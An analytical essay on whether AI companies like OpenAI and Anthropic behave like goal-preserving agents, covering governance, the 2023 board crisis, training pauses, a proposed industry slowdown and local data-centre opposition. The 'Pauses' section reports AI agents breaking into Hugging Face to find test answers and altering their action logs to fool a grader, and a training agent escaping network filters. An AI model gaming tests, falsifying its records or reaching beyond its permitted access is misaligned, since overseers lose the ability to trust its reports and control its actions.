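OpenAI still says that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. But while the directors of a non-profit must serve only its mission, OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance the mission against shareholders' interests, except where the attorneys general insisted otherwise. OpenAI had also promised that licences for AGI would benefit the non-profit and humanity, not investors, but in October 2025 it extended Microsoft's rights to its models until 2032 and included models built after AGI. These changes weakened the rules that held OpenAI to its mission. OpenAI's stated reason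 was that donations and capped returns couldn't pay for AGI.

An agent protecting its goal should have resisted these changes, but OpenAI proposed them and two state officials resisted them. Bostrom did allow for a similar case, in which an agent might change its own goals to make others more willing to deal with it. Perhaps OpenAI's leaders saw the limit on returns as a means that had stopped working rather than as part of the goal. But a purely commercial company would also have wanted the conversion, and would have conceded about as much to officials who could take it to court.

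### How a company loses its mission

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of companies to shed their social commitments under market pressure "amoral drift". Suppose a thousand people own equal shares in a company that refuses to pollute. A bidder who plans to pollute offers each of them $12 for a share worth $10. They all dislike pollution, but each knows that one sale in a thousand will hardly affect the outcome, so they sell. Directors who expect such a bid may let the company pollute first, because that raises the share price and makes the company harder to buy.

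OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to protect their boards from shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Start-ups rarely have enough cash for scarce researchers and computers, so they pay partly in shares. The employees and suppliers who receive them become what the chapter calls superstakeholders, who want profit as much as any investor does and can also cripple the company by leaving. When OpenAI's staff sold shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital in a deal that closed in February 2024, the price valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. If OpenAI issued no new shares in between, each share became worth about 2.8 times as much.

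On this account, a company can lose its goal by acquiring resources. The more compute and researchers it pays for with shares, the more influence it gives to people who may not share its purpose. This possibility gets little attention in the thesis about machines, because a robot can buy electricity without giving the power company a stake in its future.

The chapter considers ways to pay for scarce resources without creating this pressure. A company could award employees more shares if its safety record is good, but someone has to measure safety, and a danger may appear long after employees receive the shares. It could instead issue bonds that it needn't repay if it meets its social goals, or take on cheap debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Either would let it pay suppliers in cash. But nobody has shown that lenders who care about the mission could supply tens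 of billions of dollars.

The chapter presents its account of OpenAI as speculative and raises the question of whether the founders were ever really committed to safety. If they weren't, the need for capital didn't change their goal, and the company only became more open about what it had wanted all along.

### What the share offering left of Anthropic's trust

Anthropic tried to prevent this kind of drift years before it sold shares to the public. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five people with no financial interest in the company, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust holds special shares whose only important use is to elect directors. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original timetable, which had the trustees choosing one of the five directors at first, then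 two, and eventually three.

The trustees serve one-year terms and elect one another, so investors can't vote them out. But the trust agreement let the company and some large, long-standing shareholders sue to enforce its terms, which the *Harvard Law Review* chapter described as odd. Those shareholders might sue trustees who hurt the business, but are unlikely to sue ones who allowed something dangerous and profitable. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised a more basic problem, that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. If so, the trust may not do much to protect the company's goals from the shareholders it is meant to restrain.

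The November 2026 share offering left the trust with the right to elect and remove most of the board, but the trust can't fill a majority of the seats by itself. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust directly elects three of seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders' special share gives the founders a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh director, who can take or leave the seat only with the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The trust can therefore fill 43 percent of the seats alone, compared with 60 percent under the 2023 plan.

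That difference would matter in a dispute over the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has no direct power to dismiss Dario Amodei. It would need four directors to vote for his removal. If the trust's three directors voted in favour and the founders' three voted against, the seventh would decide. Dario's sister, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee that must approve the seventh director. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board. That exemption allows the founders to have a say in how the trust uses its power.

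Anthropic has also planned for when most of its founders have left and their special share has lapsed. The directors will then be split into three groups elected in different years, so a hostile buyer would have to win at least two annual votes to replace most of the board. Before the offering, the company warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

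All this looks much more like goal preservation than anything OpenAI did. But arrangements that protect a mission are hard to tell from arrangements that protect the people in charge. The founders of Google and Meta also kept shares with extra votes when their companies went public, and they didn't need a charitable mission to want that. The trust is more unusual, because a founder who cared only about money and control would have little reason to let outsiders with no stake elect any directors, unless their presence helped with recruitment or regulators. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, said that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. The trustees have not yet publicly overruled the founders on anything important, so nobody knows whether they would.

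### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board once overruled its chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023, four of its six members (Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, heard the news only minutes before the public did.

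Over the weekend, investors and senior staff pressed the board to take Altman back. It refused, and on Sunday night appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at the company. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, one of those directors, also signed. By late Tuesday Altman had his job back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

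Only the board had the legal power to reverse its decision. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and the employees had no vote. But Microsoft promised jobs to everyone who left, so the employees risked little by threatening to leave. Microsoft also ran the computers. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Outside investors were backing out of a planned purchase of employees' shares and considering valuing the company at zero. The people who supplied OpenAI's researchers, compute and capital, three of the six resources in the convergence reading, could together make the board's decision worthless.

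Whether the company resisted being stopped depends on who counts as the agent. The directors thought they were protecting the mission. One of them later said they had aimed to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission", and one director reportedly told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with it. If the board was the agent, it was willing to risk its own shutdown for its goal, and it lost. The company did resist if the agent was the whole organisation, which defended itself very effectively against its own board.

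The second description fits the prediction that agents avoid being stopped, but employees with valuable shares had a reason to save OpenAI whatever its mission was. Many were also loyal to Altman or thought the directors had explained themselves badly. An ordinary company would probably have reinstated him too. Its directors would have answered to shareholders, who rarely support suddenly firing a chief executive who has nearly tripled the value of their shares.

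### Pauses that the companies chose

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well a research model could exploit software flaws when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, the agents were looking there for answers to the test, and they later altered the records of their actions to fool the automated grader. Altman said the break-in forced OpenAI to pause model training, Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August, the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward.

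In a second incident, on 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use of tools. OpenAI would resume only after closing the gap and attacking its own system to look for others. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. The pause lasted until 1 October.

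OpenAI therefore gave up a model to comply with a limit it had set for itself. The pause probably cost little compared with what the company was spending. At Epoch AI's rate of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, the 824 megawatts at Abilene cost about $19 million a day. If the whole site had stood idle for the 11 days, the loss would have been about $211 million, or 2 percent of OpenAI's $10.9 billion operating loss in the third quarter. OpenAI could have used many of the machines to serve customers, which would have reduced the loss.

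The company also kept asking investors for money in September, much as an airline that grounds its planes after finding a fault keeps its order for new ones. A commercial developer that feared lawsuits or a worse accident would also have paused.

Anthropic delayed its next model even though no new accident had forced it to. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, would start in January instead of November. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, adds that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. Anthropic's shares had begun trading 11 days before the announcement, so pressure from the new shareholders evidently did not prevent the delay.

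It is hard to say how much Anthropic gave up. It must pay for most of its compute whether or not it trains a model, but it had more demand than it could meet, so it could use the spare capacity to sell more access to its existing models. The larger risk is that a rival will use the six weeks to get ahead. A company interested only in profit might have accepted that risk for security or reputation, but it would have had less reason to do so while it was ahead and its competitors had promised nothing in return.

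### A slowdown that everyone joins

Amodei had called for a general slowdown on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and a more capable swarm of agents that behaved like the ones in the Hugging Face break-in could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
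- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
- The United States and its allies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone, and the other two depend on other people. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and that it wouldn't mean a halt to training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover this, or why it would then act on it.

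Lawfare quotes one leading developer as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. The offer is welcome, but it is little evidence of the company's goal. Companies that build capacity only because their rivals might are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain if they all stopped together but none gains by stopping alone. An agreement that held them all back would appeal to them whether they wanted money, power or safety.

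Critics saw a commercial motive in Amodei's proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that the company calling for a slower race was winning it, and The American Conservative argued that expensive rules would protect large developers from small ones. Anthropic replied, in a post archived by The Code, that its proposals would slow the most advanced models but not those catching up, and that the California safety law it supported exempts companies below $500 million.

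The dispute is about which companies would have to slow down. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a challenger. If both work at half speed for a year, Anthropic keeps its lead. If only Anthropic does, the challenger catches up. A company that wanted to stay dominant would therefore support a rule that slowed everyone and oppose one that slowed only the leader. Anthropic says it prefers the second kind, at least when the challengers are smaller companies. Its support for a law that erased its lead would be strong evidence that it puts safety above power, but Congress hasn't passed one.

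The first legal response came on 18 September, when four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so to give subscribers less for their money. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the suit relies largely on events on the day of Amodei's essay, when Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably in public. The suit also cites a July statement on the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories had signed that statement, which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

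Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to let developers discuss safety. Altman replied that they didn't need to wait for one. President Trump dismissed the idea and called the danger of AI taking over the world a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

Antitrust law may make it risky for developers to stop together, but it doesn't prevent any of them from stopping alone, and the plaintiffs said they had no objection to that. A developer that blames the law for its speed is therefore in effect saying that it won't slow down unless its rivals do. Anthropic went a little further in November by delaying its model without an agreement.

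Outside evaluators could make such promises easier to check. thezvi credits Anthropic and then OpenAI with giving them access, but says it has been less than an employee would have, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator on such a contract can report a problem but may hesitate to offend the client, and Amodei's first step doesn't give evaluators the power to stop a training run.

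### Voters and data centres

The subscribers' suit is an example of a pattern Ngo described in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024). He argued that the world has strong defences against people who seek power, and that these often work whatever reasons those people give. Because stated reasons are so often excuses, the public looks at who would gain power. He was thinking mostly of AI safety advocates, who had faced hostile journalism and a movement for openly available AI, but he noted that large companies face the same wariness.

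The elections of 3 November 2026 tested this idea on a much larger scale. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that voters approved dozens of local measures to limit AI infrastructure. Texas, where OpenAI has its largest working site, elected a governor who wants an immediate moratorium on data centre development. Democratic victories for governor in several states could expose half of the country's proposed AI data centre capacity to stricter local scrutiny, according to *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026). The industry's political spending did not prevent these results.

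The research group Data Center Watch counted at least 45 data center projects, worth $68 billion, that local opponents disrupted in some way in the second quarter of 2026. At Epoch AI's building cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, that would be about 1.5 gigawatts, less than a fifth of what OpenAI plans for its Ohio campus. The capacity actually lost may be smaller, because disrupted projects may go ahead later or move to another county.

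These results support Ngo's claim in one important respect. The developers' missions gave them no protection, because a moratorium blocks a data centre meant for curing cancer as well as one meant for advertising. It is less clear that voters were reacting to the developers' power. People also oppose landfills and motorways, whose owners don't plan to transform the world, and noise and higher electricity bills are reason enough to oppose a large building. In June, before the votes, Amodei offered a third explanation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes him as calling the opposition "largely a symbol or outlet" for wider economic worries about AI. If he is right, cheaper electricity won't end the opposition.

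OpenAI published its National Community Compact two days after the election, though it said it had been working on it for months. It promised to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades its sites need, and to cut their power use when demand peaks. It also offered financial guarantees in case it cancels a project. Without them, a utility's other customers might have to pay for, say, a $200 million power line built for a campus that OpenAI then abandoned. OpenAI will publish construction plans and noise forecasts in advance, set goals for local hiring and report on its progress every year.

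It also gave up non-disclosure agreements with local officials, which had kept residents from learning what a company planned to build. It will still ask for secrecy about security, trade secrets and competitively sensitive information, so how much residents learn will depend largely on how broadly it interprets that last category. This openness is close to what Ngo recommended. He thought people are less likely to see a project as a grab for power if its backers concentrate on informing the public.

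The compact is the clearest case of a developer adapting so that it can keep acquiring resources. Its terms cover how OpenAI builds and who pays, but don't limit how much it builds. A mining company facing local opposition would offer much the same things for the same reason. OpenAI also asked lawmakers to make some of the terms compulsory for all developers, which would impose similar costs on its rivals, and to reward companies that use less power at peak times, which might let it recover some of its own costs.

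Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, accepted that some projects might be late. He said that anyone who wants to build in a community has to do it with the community, and that the election result was a message people had to listen to. OpenAI signed its contract with TensorWave the same month.
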